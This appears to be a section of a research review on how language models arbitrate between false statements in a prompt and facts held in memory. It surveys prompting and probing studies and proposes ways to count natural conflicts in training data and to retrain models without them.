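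Larger models generally relied more on memory, partly because small models hadn't learned many of the facts. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of remembered answers ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the relation. A correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model gave a greater share of remembered answers.

To test the effect of frequency, the team used how often a country's name appears in a general collection of web, news and Wikipedia text, since the training data of most of these models is private. They counted a model as supporting Yu's finding if the rank correlation between a country's frequency and the model's reliance on memory was at least 0.3, and if remembered answers were at least 5 percentage points more common for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. Pythia-12B, for example,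 gave the remembered capital for 11% of prompts about the rarest countries and 75% of those about the most frequent.

If models learn to handle conflicts from natural examples in their training text, we would expect this frequency effect, because Kim and colleagues' models learned to follow memory for common people when their training text contained errors. But a model that adds the scores from recall and copying would also show the effect, since it recalls common facts more strongly. The effect is therefore only weak evidence for premise 3.

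Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show the effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned even rarely mentioned capitals well, because they were trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion, or that general word frequency is a poor stand-in for frequency in Qwen's training data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the remembered capital for at most 2.4% of prompts in any tenth of the countries, which left little room for a difference. That doesn't explain why the base model of the same size also showed no upward trend, since it gave the remembered capital for 21% to 32% of prompts.

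### Effects that practice on natural conflicts would predict

Fouilhé and colleagues also varied the prompts without changing the fact. The table shows how often the models preferred the city in the prompt to the one in memory.

| Change to the prompt | Models | Preference for the city in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| State the falsehood twice instead of once | Seven Pythia models | From 29–96% to 85–97% |
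| Replace the false sentence with a passage of about 120 tokens supporting it | All 31 models | Up by 1 to 57 points, median 19 |
| Write "is not London" instead of "is London" | Pythia-12B | From 51% to 9% |
| Write "is not London" instead of "is London" | Pythia-160M | From 96% to 97% |
| Insert 128 tokens about plant cells before the question | Pythia-2.8B | From 29% to 93% |
| Insert 128 tokens about plant cells before the question | Ministral-3 Base 3B | Down by 39 points |

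The supporting passage shifted every model in the direction expected from training on natural text. A text that spends a paragraph on London as the capital of Poland will probably name London again, and repeating the claim is a similar cue. However, both changes also add text that a copying pathway can draw on, so the same result could come from a model that never compares the two claims.

Negation is a better test because it reverses the claim but leaves the city in place. "The capital of Poland is not London" agrees with the model's memory, so it creates no conflict. Pythia-12B mostly gave the capital it had memorized. Pythia-160M preferred the city named in the prompt as often as it did without the negation, and the one-billion-parameter model still preferred that city for 68% of prompts. These small models seem to copy a city mentioned in the right position, whether or not the text claims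 that it is the capital. They probably did not learn this from natural conflicts in pretraining text, since a text that denies a claim seldom goes on to assert it.

Du and colleagues examined finer differences in how a text words a claim. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each true answer with a false one, and wrote each false claim in all 19 of their styles. They then asked each model a yes-or-no question about each answer, and counted it as persuaded only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. On average across the 18 models, formal language and appeals to an authority such as the World Factbook were especially persuasive. Weak claims ("might be") and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes") were especially unpersuasive.

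A reader of the web would learn to use these cues in the same way, but a model could also learn them from text without conflicts, because a writer who uses "might" or "my brother believes" doesn't commit to the claim. The most persuasive styles also included baby talk, as in "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." It is harder to see why practice on disputed claims would make a model trust this style, although adults mostly use it for simple truths.

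### Effects it would not predict

The plant-cell passage mentions no country or capital, yet it more than tripled the share of prompts on which Pythia-2.8B preferred the false city. Recency can't explain this, because the passage moves the false statement further from the question. When Fouilhé and colleagues put the passage first, so that the false statement came immediately before the question, the share was only 41%. With the passage, many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models instead relied more on memory. These families trained on different data, so some variation is expected. But if all of them had learned from web text to handle conflicts well, irrelevant text shouldn't change any model's choices this much.

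Putting true sentences about other countries' capitals between a false statement about a capital and the question made the Pythia models less likely to follow the false statement. This could be a learned response, since a page that lists other capitals correctly is probably about the real world. But the true sentences also add many competing city names, which could weaken copying without any judgement about the page.

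The wording of the question had some of the largest effects. Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered capital for 0% of prompts of the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and 95% of prompts of the form "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest shift from wording as 80 percentage points, while the body gives 95. The lower figure resembles a result that the body reports for the Pythia models alone, so it may come from an earlier version of the analysis.

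The model may be using cues that are informative in natural text, since "of course" usually introduces something the reader already knows and a question after a passage resembles a reading exercise. Such a shift therefore isn't necessarily a failure of learned arbitration. However, the wording "Poland's capital is" moved the Pythia models strongly towards memory when it came directly after the false statement, but towards the false statement when the plant-cell passage came between them. This reversal is harder to explain by such cues, because nothing in the meaning of the phrase accounts for it.

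*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the study by Ortu and colleagues and found a similar sensitivity. The original prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which encourages the model to repeat the sentence it has just read. GPT-2 small gave the remembered answer to only 5% of these prompts. When the second sentence was replaced with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", the share rose to 50%, although the two sets of prompts were not identical.

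They also replaced "Redefine" with other words. Remembered answers made up 6.4% after "Assess", 3.4% after "Fact Check" and 1.9% after "Review". GPT-2 small repeated the claim slightly more often after "Fact Check" than after "Redefine", although a fact-check label might be expected to have the opposite effect. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that these labels often introduce headlines about claims that journalists have confirmed. That is possible, but it is easy to find a natural cue that explains a result once the result is known. A proper test of premise 3 would require predicting the direction of an effect from counts of how such phrases are used in the training text.

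Some of these prompts also involved a different conflict from the intended one. The original study described its prompts as facts that the model completed correctly, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's first choice was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts in its set. Over half of that set concerned vehicles or computers and electronics, and many of the products had names like "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". These names include the correct company, so the model could copy the "remembered" answer from the prompt. This might explain why strengthening two attention heads that suppress copying of the false answer made the model favor the correct answer more often mainly in these subjects.

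### Artificial and real conflicts

If models use the same process to resolve artificial and real conflicts, they should treat both alike once the relevant cues are matched. Hagström and colleagues found that models treated CounterFact's template sentences differently from evidence from the web, but the two kinds of text differed in so many ways that the cause is unclear.

Kortukov and colleagues report that real documents conflicted with a model's memory on 14% to 82% of questions, depending on the model and question set. A question counts as a conflict when the model's answer from memory is wrong and the document contradicts it. On Natural Questions, one of the sets, the rate was 54% for Llama2-7B and 39% for the stronger Mixtral-8x7B. Both models had the same questions and documents, so the difference must come from the models' knowledge. The rates therefore mostly measure the models' errors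 and are weak evidence that natural conflict is common. Some of the questions also make little sense without their document. For example, a question about the main performer at "this year's halftime show" doesn't give the year.

The models rarely kept their wrong answers after reading the document, but they didn't always take the right answer from it. Llama2-7B gave the correct answer in 77% of cases on average and changed to a different wrong answer in 21%. It was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its original answer when that answer appeared in the document. For example, the model had answered Beyoncé for the halftime show, and the document named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest.

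To test whether the mention itself was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, another of the question sets, Llama2-7B then kept its wrong answer in 12.0% of cases, up from 0.4%. A reader practised in weighing claims would ignore an answer labelled unrelated. Llama2-7B's behaviour resembles Pythia's after "is not London", because in both cases mentioning an answer makes it more likely even though the text doesn't support it. The weakness also appears with real documents, so the strangeness of the Poland prompt can't be its only cause.

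*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of conflict while testing methods that make a model follow its context. One of these, context-aware decoding, computes the model's probabilities with and without the document, then exaggerates the difference. The table gives the share of LLaMA2-13B's answers that exactly matched the answer in the document.

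| Questions | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial conflicts | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Real conflicts | 38.5% | 40.5% |
| No conflict | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The method raised the score by 7 points on artificial conflicts but only 2 on real ones. Its score gradually rose as the team mixed a larger share of artificial conflicts into conflict-free questions, but not when they mixed in real conflicts instead. The gap between artificial and real conflicts varied by model. The method raised OPT-6.7B's score by 22 points on artificial conflicts and 9 on real ones, but lowered FLAN-T5-3B's score by about 6 points on both.

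Yuan and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't judge such methods on artificial conflicts alone, and suggest that real conflicts may be harder or more subtle. The way they selected questions could also explain the different results. They counted a conflict as real when the model's own knowledge was inadequate, which, judging by their scores, was the case for about 77% of the Natural Questions examples. The artificial conflicts came from replacing correct answers in documents, presumably including many that the model knew. Subtracting the influence of memory helps most when memory is strong, so the results may have differed because the model had stronger memories to override in the artificial conflicts. A single learned procedure should respond to that difference in strength.

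Only one of these comparisons found that natural and artificial conflicts were equivalent. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, built a benchmark from the logs of business systems in China that retrieve documents to answer questions. The logs contained only 27 cases with conflicting documents, so the team created another 282. Averaged over 13 models, responses recognised the conflict in 36.0% of natural cases and 32.2% of artificial ones. The team called the two equivalent because the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay within 20 percentage points of zero.

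That margin is very wide for a rate of about a third, since recognition rates of 36% and 20% could count as equivalent. With only 27 natural cases, each case changes the rate by 3.7 points, about the size of the observed difference. For a single model with these rates, sampling error would give an interval of roughly 19 points either side of the observed difference, extending beyond the margin. Averaging over models reduces the error, but the reduction is limited because all the models faced the same 27 cases.

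The natural and artificial cases differed clearly on another measure, the share of a response's claims that the documents supported, which was 82.7% for natural cases and 68.4% for artificial ones. Even this 14-point gap is smaller than the margin. The study also doesn't measure which document the model relied on, so it provides little evidence that models resolve artificial and natural conflicts in the same way.

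### Whether the model registers the conflict

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of conflict inside the model. They assembled 5,781 cases in which passages in the prompt conflict and divided them into six types, including outdated information, misinformation and different people with the same name. For each type, they paired conflicting inputs with consistent versions and recorded the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states to tell the two versions apart.

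The classifiers' AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen conflicting input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so chance is 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle-to-late layers for most types of conflict. Conflicts over dates and shared names became detectable earliest, and misinformation and conflicts that require inference later. The order was similar in GPT-OSS-20B.

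This suggests that conflicting inputs leave a recognisable trace in the hidden states, provided the paired versions didn't also differ in something simpler, such as length or style. It doesn't show that the trace affects the model's choice. A classifier could probably also tell from the hidden states whether a passage uses British or American spelling, but that needn't affect which city the model names as a country's capital. The same Llama model chose the correct answer for only 19.5% of the temporal conflicts and 27.5% of those involving misinformation, so information about the conflict was often available when the choice was wrong.

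Researchers could test whether the model uses the trace by altering the hidden state along the direction the classifier found and seeing whether the choice changes. Yang and colleagues altered hidden states along a different direction, one designed to reduce the model's preference for whichever passage came first. This raised Llama's accuracy on conflicts over time to 38.7%, which is evidence that the preference contributes to wrong choices. The result doesn't show whether the conflict signal has any role.

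The trace also does not show that the model learned about conflict from disagreements in its training text. The researchers supplied the category of conflict when they labelled the classifier's examples. The model only had to represent the passages' content in enough detail for a classifier to distinguish conflicting passages from consistent ones, and such representations also help predict consistent text. If the same classifier worked much worse on a model pretrained without contradictions, that would be evidence that conflicts in the training text had produced the trace.

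### Whether unstable answers show that conflict is unfamiliar

Language models change their answers when someone rewords a familiar question, even if it involves no conflict. Kortukov and colleagues, for instance, tried several prompts on held-out questions and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. These large effects of wording and filler therefore don't prove that conflict prompts are off-distribution. To attribute the instability to the conflict, we need to know how much the same change of wording affects a matched prompt without a conflict.

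For a given question wording $w$, let $b_w$ be the log odds of Warsaw over London when the prompt contains no false statement, and $c_w$ the log odds when it does. The influence of the false statement is then

$$s_w = b_w - c_w$$

The wording has changed the influence of the statement only if $s_w$ differs between wordings. In this invented example, in which the model can answer only Warsaw or London, the influence is the same for both:

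| Wording | $b_w$ | $c_w$ | $s_w$ | Probability of Warsaw without the statement | Probability of Warsaw with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Q: … A:" | 6 | −1 | 7 | 99.8% | 27% |
| "Of course, …" | 9 | 2 | 7 | 99.99% | 88% |

The probability of Warsaw in the conflict prompt differs by 61 percentage points between the two wordings, although the false statement has the same influence in both. Both baseline probabilities are close to 100%, so researchers need to compare them in log odds, as they should for knockouts.

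Fouilhé and colleagues measured recall without a conflict for only one wording, "The capital of Poland is" and its equivalents, so their results don't show how much of the 95-point shift was specific to conflict. Dotsinski and colleagues kept a reworded question only if the model answered it correctly without the false statement, so the rise from 5% to 50% was not due to questions that the model could answer in only one form. But this check covered only the model's first choice, so differences in the strength of recall could still explain part of the rise.

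Stable answers wouldn't prove that a model is familiar with conflict prompts either. The GPT-2 models varied least with question wording, by 7 to 16 points, largely because they followed the prompt in nearly every case. A model that always copies the prompt would give stable answers even if it had learned nothing about conflict.

The prompts with "is not London" give a rough baseline for the effect of filler, because they mention the same city without the conflict. Adding the plant-cell passage after the false statement raised the share of prompts on which Pythia-2.8B preferred the city in the prompt by 64 points. Adding it after the denial raised the share by 55 points, from 9% to 64%. Most of the effect therefore appeared without any conflict, so how this model copies from text in general explains it better than unfamiliarity with disagreement does.

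## How to measure the conflicts a model meets in training

Prompting a finished model can show how it responds to a conflict, but not whether it learned that response from conflicts in its training text. To find out, researchers would have to count those conflicts, compare them with conflict prompts, and train models on text with the conflicts removed. Most of the tools for this exist, but nobody seems to have combined them.

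| Task | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Count repeated mentions of facts | Public training corpora, with the original training order for some models | The count itself |
| Detect disagreements | Systems that extract claims and judge contradictions, tested on Wikipedia | A test of such systems on training windows |
| Record the form of each disagreement | Categories for conflicts between documents | A table of how often cues disagree |
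| Compare conflict prompts with natural conflicts | Statistical detectors of unfamiliar text | Matching by structure and cues |
| Test causation | Removal experiments on other abilities | Retraining with natural conflicts removed |

### Repeated mentions as the unit

Conflicts need to be counted in a unit that corresponds to something the model trains on. A good candidate is the repeated mention, a place where the text gives a value for a fact after giving one earlier in the same training window. If an article gives a bridge's opening date as 1932 and later as 1934, the second date is a repeated mention that disagrees with the first. The conflict rate $p$ is the share of repeated mentions that disagree with the earlier value, and it sets the ceiling on copying.

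*Where Knowledge Collides* counts two biographies as conflicting if they describe the same person and differ in exactly one attribute. This works for artificial text, but natural passages about the same person rarely differ in only one attribute. For web text, a workable definition is that two passages conflict if they give incompatible values for the same subject, attribute and time. Differences in scope or definition should be counted separately, since they also expose the model to two competing values.

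Researchers would have to examine the text windows the model was trained on, because joining and cutting documents to make them changes which claims appear together. This is possible for some open models. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small Pythia models on the original data in the original order.

Counting disagreements within windows misses texts that repeat the same falsehood, which also affect how a model responds to the Poland prompt. The count should therefore also compare each mention with the value that the corpus usually gives:

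| Earlier mention | Later mention | What would predict the later mention |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Recall or copying |
| Sydney | Canberra | Recall |
| Sydney | Sydney | Copying |
| Canberra | Sydney | Neither |

Suppose 1,000 windows call Sydney the capital of Australia, and 900 of them later repeat this while 100 switch to Canberra. Training on these windows rewards copying nine times as often as recall. But if the 900 are mostly from novels and the 100 mostly from news articles, a model could learn to copy in novels and recall in news articles, so researchers should report the figures separately for each kind of text.

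Corpus-search tools can help establish the usual value. Infini-gram counts exact strings of any length in corpora of trillions of tokens, so a researcher can compare how often "the capital of Australia is" precedes each city. OLMoTrace finds passages in the training data of the open OLMo models that match a model's output word for word. But exact matching misses paraphrases, such as "Canberra, the Australian capital", and doesn't distinguish pages that state a claim from pages that quote it to reject it. Researchers therefore need another method to check the possible conflicts these tools find.

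### Detecting rare disagreements

A detector would extract the claims in each window, match those about the same attribute of the same subject, and judge whether their values conflict. People would then check a sample. Semnani and colleagues used much the same procedure in their Wikipedia study, but this detector would not have to search millions of articles for the second claim, because both claims are in the same window.

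Extracting facts and judging whether they conflict would still be difficult. To build a benchmark, Semnani and colleagues had a language model extract 89,300 facts from Wikipedia, then used an automatic filter to select 1,880 that looked inconsistent. Annotators removed the facts that did not match their source paragraphs, which left 955. A badly extracted fact can seem to contradict the rest of Wikipedia, so the filter probably selected many such errors.

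The best automatic system had an AUC of 75.1% on the test half of this benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. False alarms came from rounded numbers, translated names, facts about different dates, and beliefs that the system mistook for assertions. All the systems also confused people or things with the same name. A detector would probably do better on ordinary text, because the benchmark's consistent facts were selected because they looked inconsistent. But even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if real conflicts are rare.

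Suppose that a detector flags 80% of real conflicts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of agreeing pairs (its specificity). It flags 1.1% of all pairs. In a million pairs, the numbers would be:

| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts | 1,266 | 1,013 |
| Agreeing pairs | 998,734 | 9,987 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,000 |

Only 9% of the flagged pairs really conflict, and the true rate is about 0.13%. To get this figure, let $q$ be the share of pairs flagged, $\pi$ the true conflict rate, $S_e$ the sensitivity and $S_p$ the specificity. The flagged pairs consist of the conflicts found and the false alarms:

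$$q = \pi S_e + (1-\pi)(1-S_p)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1} = \frac{0.011 + 0.99 - 1}{0.80 + 0.99 - 1} \approx 0.0013$$

The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the specificity were 98.9% instead of 99%, the estimate would be zero, and if it were 99.1%, the estimate would be 0.25%. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 38,000 agreeing pairs.

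Checking the flagged pairs by hand takes much less work. If people check 1,000 of them and confirm 92, the estimated conflict rate is 9.2% of the 1.1% of pairs that were flagged, or 0.10% of all pairs, with a margin of about 0.02 points. This estimate omits conflicts the detector missed, which would be about one in 3,900 of the unflagged pairs. Finding those by checking unflagged pairs at random would be slow, so researchers could instead concentrate on pairs that scored just below the threshold, or plant known conflicts in the text and count how many the detector finds. Planted conflicts may be easier to find than natural ones, so this last method could overestimate the detector's sensitivity.

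The Wikipedia study had fewer false alarms per real conflict because conflicts were more common there. People confirmed 23 of the system's 44 flags. The other 21 were false alarms, which amounted to about 3% of the facts without a confirmed contradiction. If a system with that false-alarm rate caught 80% of real conflicts, and the true conflict rate were 0.13%, only about one flag in 30 would be a real conflict.

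### Recording the form of a disagreement

For each confirmed conflict, annotators should record whether the text marks the disagreement, which claim comes later, how often each claim appears, and what source the text gives for each. If the text mentions the fact again, they should also record which claim it agrees with there. They should take the first four cues only from text before that mention, because the model can't use text it hasn't reached. For example, a correction notice at the bottom of a page can't help the model predict a date in the middle.

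The next step is to find the conflicts in which cues select different claims, and see which claim the text follows. This table uses invented results for 100,000 conflicts:

| Pair of cues | Conflicts in which they disagree | What the later text follows |
|---|---|---|
| Recency and repetition | 4,000 | The more recent claim in 3,100, the more repeated one in 900 |
| Recency and source | 600 | The more recent claim in 290, the better-sourced one in 310 |
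| Repetition and source | 40 | The more repeated claim in 10, the better-sourced one in 30 |

Training on this text would reward a preference for recency over repetition. It would teach almost no preference between recency and source, unless some other feature distinguished the cases where recency prevails from those where source does. Source seems to prevail over repetition more often than not, but with only 40 cases, the true share of cases where it does could be from about 60% to 86%.

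A full analysis would also tabulate larger combinations of cues, since recency and repetition may favour one claim in a conflict prompt while source and marking favour another. Researchers would need an automatic labeller to find enough examples of the rare combinations. They would need to correct its errors in the same way as the detector's, because a few mistakes among tens of thousands of ordinary cases could outnumber the real exceptions.

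### Small shares and large counts

The number of conflicts in a corpus depends on its size $T$ in tokens, the window length $W$, the number $m$ of repeated mentions per window, and the share $p$ that disagree:

$$\text{conflicts} = \frac{T}{W} \times m \times p$$

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, split into windows of 4,096 tokens. Each window has five repeated mentions, and 0.1% of all repeated mentions conflict. These four numbers are invented. The corpus has about 2.4 billion windows and 12.2 billion repeated mentions, so it contains about 12 million conflicts, or one for every 200 windows.

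A sceptic could point out that the model gains little from handling these conflicts well. If each fact has 200 possible values, a calibrated model that only copies has a loss of 0.013 nats per repeated mention at this conflict rate, or 0.000016 nats per token when averaged over the whole corpus. A language model's average loss is typically around 2 nats per token, so handling conflicts perfectly would reduce it by less than 0.001%.

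A defender of the reply could say that, among 12 million examples, even a rare combination of cues might occur often enough to learn from. The 40 conflicts between repetition and source in the invented sample would correspond to nearly 5,000 in this corpus, so the model would see far more of them than the annotators did.

An experiment on in-context learning shows that a tiny share of text can sometimes matter. In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) looked for the pretraining text that supports this ability in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*. They searched 2.5 million windows of text from the training corpus of Meta's OPT-6.7B for those that would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on prompts with worked examples.

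They then trained the finished model further on fewer than 2,000 of the selected windows. When they used spam detection to guide the selection, the model's accuracy at spotting spam rose from 45% to 65%, compared with 47% after training on as many random windows. On four of the six tasks, the model did better after training on windows selected using that task than after training on random ones. The selected windows didn't help on most tasks when the prompts contained no examples, so they seem to have helped the model learn from examples rather than do the tasks in general.

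However, Han and colleagues chose these windows for their expected effect and used them on a model that had already finished pretraining, so their result doesn't show that 2,000 windows, or 12 million conflicts, would teach an ability from scratch.

A large count of conflicts can also exaggerate how much training the model gets in resolving them. Hundreds of websites may print the same corrected news story, so researchers should count distinct conflicts as well as copies. Many conflicts will concern facts the model never learned, so they can't train it to choose between its memory and the text in its context window. In others, a general habit such as following the latest statement may already predict the next mention so well that the model has little left to learn.

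Neither the share nor the count therefore shows that a model learned arbitration from conflicts. They show how much opportunity it had.

### How close conflict prompts are to natural conflicts

After labelling natural conflicts, researchers could look for the closest match to each conflict prompt. For the Poland prompt, they could report how many natural conflicts also have an unmarked false claim with no source, a rival claim in memory and an immediate question. If none have all of these properties, they could report which ones the closest matches lack.

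A coarse enough description would match almost any prompt, so researchers should choose in advance which properties to compare and keep only those that affect the model's answers in separate tests. The comparison may need to be detailed, because Li and colleagues found that attention heads change roles from one kind of conflict to another.

Statistical detectors can also measure closeness. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used one to check whether edited texts were natural enough to test explanations of a model's decisions. They computed the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts, which is higher for texts when the model assigns them lower probability. They set a threshold at the 99th percentile of these values and treated any edited text above it as out-of-distribution.

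The table shows the share of edited film reviews that crossed the threshold. Each range covers the results for three ways of choosing which words to edit. "Instruction-tuned" and "fine-tuned" refer to two versions of Google's Gemma-2b. The fine-tuned version was trained specifically to classify these reviews.

| Edit | Instruction-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with an unknown-word marker | 97–100% | 1–2% |
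| Delete words | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Have another language model rewrite the words | 1–11% | 0–2% |

The fine-tuned model flagged almost no text as unusual, not even reviews full of meaningless markers. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to fine-tuning, which makes models less sensitive to unnatural text. A model that flags nothing may therefore just be a poor detector. To test conflict prompts, researchers should use the pretrained model whose training text they are studying.

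Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also distinguish changes in style from changes in meaning, and chose likelihood because it is suited to detecting changes in style. A fluent prompt could therefore pass the test even if its combination of cues never occurred in training. Conversely, a low likelihood may reflect only the conflict, as with the false city in the Poland prompt.

Comparing conflict prompts with natural conflicts of similar length, rather than with ordinary text, would reduce this second problem. A flagged prompt would then be stranger than nearly all natural conflicts. The comparison should use far more than 200 texts, because with 200 the threshold depends on the two or three strangest.

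A test of behaviour would be more informative than either measure. Researchers could turn a natural conflict into the Poland prompt one property at a time, removing the source, then the correction label, then the surrounding article. At each stage they would measure how far the false statement shifts the log odds. If natural conflicts with the same cues predict each shift, the model is probably using the same procedure throughout. A sudden shift that those conflicts don't predict would show which property makes the prompt a poor substitute for natural text.

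### Retraining models without natural conflicts

The most direct way to find out what models learn from natural conflicts is to train models on text without them. Experiments on a finished model can't replace this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, makes this point about induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Disabling an induction head in a finished model can show that the model needs it for some ability, but not that the head's formation caused that ability to develop.

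Nobody seems to have retrained a model on web text with the conflicts removed, but researchers have done similar experiments on in-context learning. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that in-context learning comes from pairs of phrases with a similar pattern in the same context window, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on the earlier phrases and measured how much better it predicted the later one.

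They replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, then continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the altered text. The models' in-context learning accuracy, measured above chance, was 51.1% lower than that of models trained on clean text. Altering the same number of random tokens lowered it by only 1.5%. When they fine-tuned the models on each task instead of giving examples in the prompt, both groups performed about equally well, so the models trained on altered text hadn't simply become worse at the tasks.

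This design can't be copied directly for conflicts, because replacing a later value with a random token would create a new disagreement. The GPT-2 models had also already finished pretraining, so the random tokens may have made them unlearn an ability, which is different from never developing it. Chen and colleagues chose continued training because training from scratch was too expensive.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) provide a better template in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on unchanged text, but ignored the loss on every token that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same two-token sequence. These tokens made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. Repeated text remained in the model's context, but training did not directly reward copying it.

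A control model was trained for the first 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens ignored at random. It then repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model and 13.3% for the model trained without the reward for copying. The choice of tokens, rather than their number, therefore caused the drop.

To apply this method to conflicts, researchers could ignore the loss only on repeated mentions that disagree with an earlier mention. The control would ignore the loss on an equal number of agreeing mentions, matched for topic and position. Both models would see the same text, but only the control would be trained directly on the conflicting mentions. Further runs could also ignore the loss on repeated values that agree with the context window but differ from the usual value. This would cover consistent errors and fiction, where copying from the context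 predicts the text better than memory does.

A second experiment could delete whole windows that contain conflicts and compare the result with deleting the same number of random windows. Deleting whole windows also prevents the model from learning indirectly from the text around a conflict. But conflicts may cluster in history articles and forum threads, so deleting them would also change the mix of subjects. Matching the random windows by subject would reduce this problem. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares training runs with equal computing budgets. It notes that earlier studies of how copying circuits develop mostly used artificial tasks or changed the model's objective or architecture, rather than changing only natural training text.

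The detector's errors matter here too. In the invented corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 132 million repeated mentions, of which fewer than 10 million would be real conflicts. If every flag were in a different window, deleting those windows would remove 5.4% of the corpus. About 2.4 million conflicts would remain, a rate of 0.02%. If the model's behaviour didn't change, those remaining conflicts might be the reason.

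Researchers could test the effect of conflicts by training some models on text with most conflicts removed, some on unaltered text, and others on text with extra conflicts that have the same forms and cues as the natural ones. A steady change in behaviour as conflicts increase would be stronger evidence of an effect than a difference between two models.

Researchers should also test the models at several points in training, because removing natural conflicts might delay arbitration without preventing it. Chen, Luo and Pan found this pattern with induction heads in four small Pythia models. They estimated which training samples most affected the heads, then excluded those samples from the weight updates during a critical period. This delayed the heads or held them back, while excluding equally many random samples had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength in both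 cases. In one run, they continued to develop even when the team excluded 95% of the samples in that period.

Each version of the training text would need several runs with different random seeds, given how much Liao and Liang's otherwise identical models differed. With five runs per version, an experiment would reliably detect a difference only if it were at least about twice the standard deviation between seeds. Şahin and colleagues based their main results on one seed per version, with two supplementary runs. The models must also be large enough, and train for long enough, to learn the facts in the test prompts.

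The main outcome should be the influence of a false statement, measured in log odds, for facts that all the models recall. Researchers should measure it on both conflict prompts and natural conflicts held out of training.

| Result of removing natural conflicts | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Responses to conflict prompts change more than in the control | The reply: natural conflicts taught the model something that conflict prompts engage |
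| Only responses to natural conflicts change | The objection: the model learned from natural conflicts, but conflict prompts don't engage what it learned |
| Responses change equally in the control | Neither, because the loss of training text in general could explain the change |
| Responses to conflict prompts vary widely between seeds, with or without removal | The objection: the training text doesn't determine the response |
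| Responses stay the same and vary little between seeds | A third possibility, that the ability comes from other text |

In-context learning provides precedents for the third possibility. In Şahin's experiment, removing the reward for copying left other kinds of in-context learning largely intact. On 34 tasks whose answers the model had to produce rather than copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% to the normal model's 15.1%. Chen and colleagues found that in-context copying depended on text that wasn't repetitive, since accuracy on a copying task fell by 81.8% when they altered only parallel phrases that were not repetitions.

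Responses to conflict prompts could similarly come from training on text without conflicts, as in the two-layer transformer that Li and colleagues analysed. The reply would then be wrong about the source of the behaviour, but the objection would also be much weaker, because the model would be using pathways it learned from ordinary text. Agreement between seeds would show that the random initial weights didn't determine the response. The architecture still might, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a different one.

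Retraining could also test whether conflict prompts show how a model works when its sources agree. Researchers could train models with and without natural conflicts, then apply attention knockouts to both on prompts whose sources agree. If only the models trained with conflicts resembled Model B, natural conflicts would have made conflict prompts more similar to the training data but less informative about how the model processes ordinary text.
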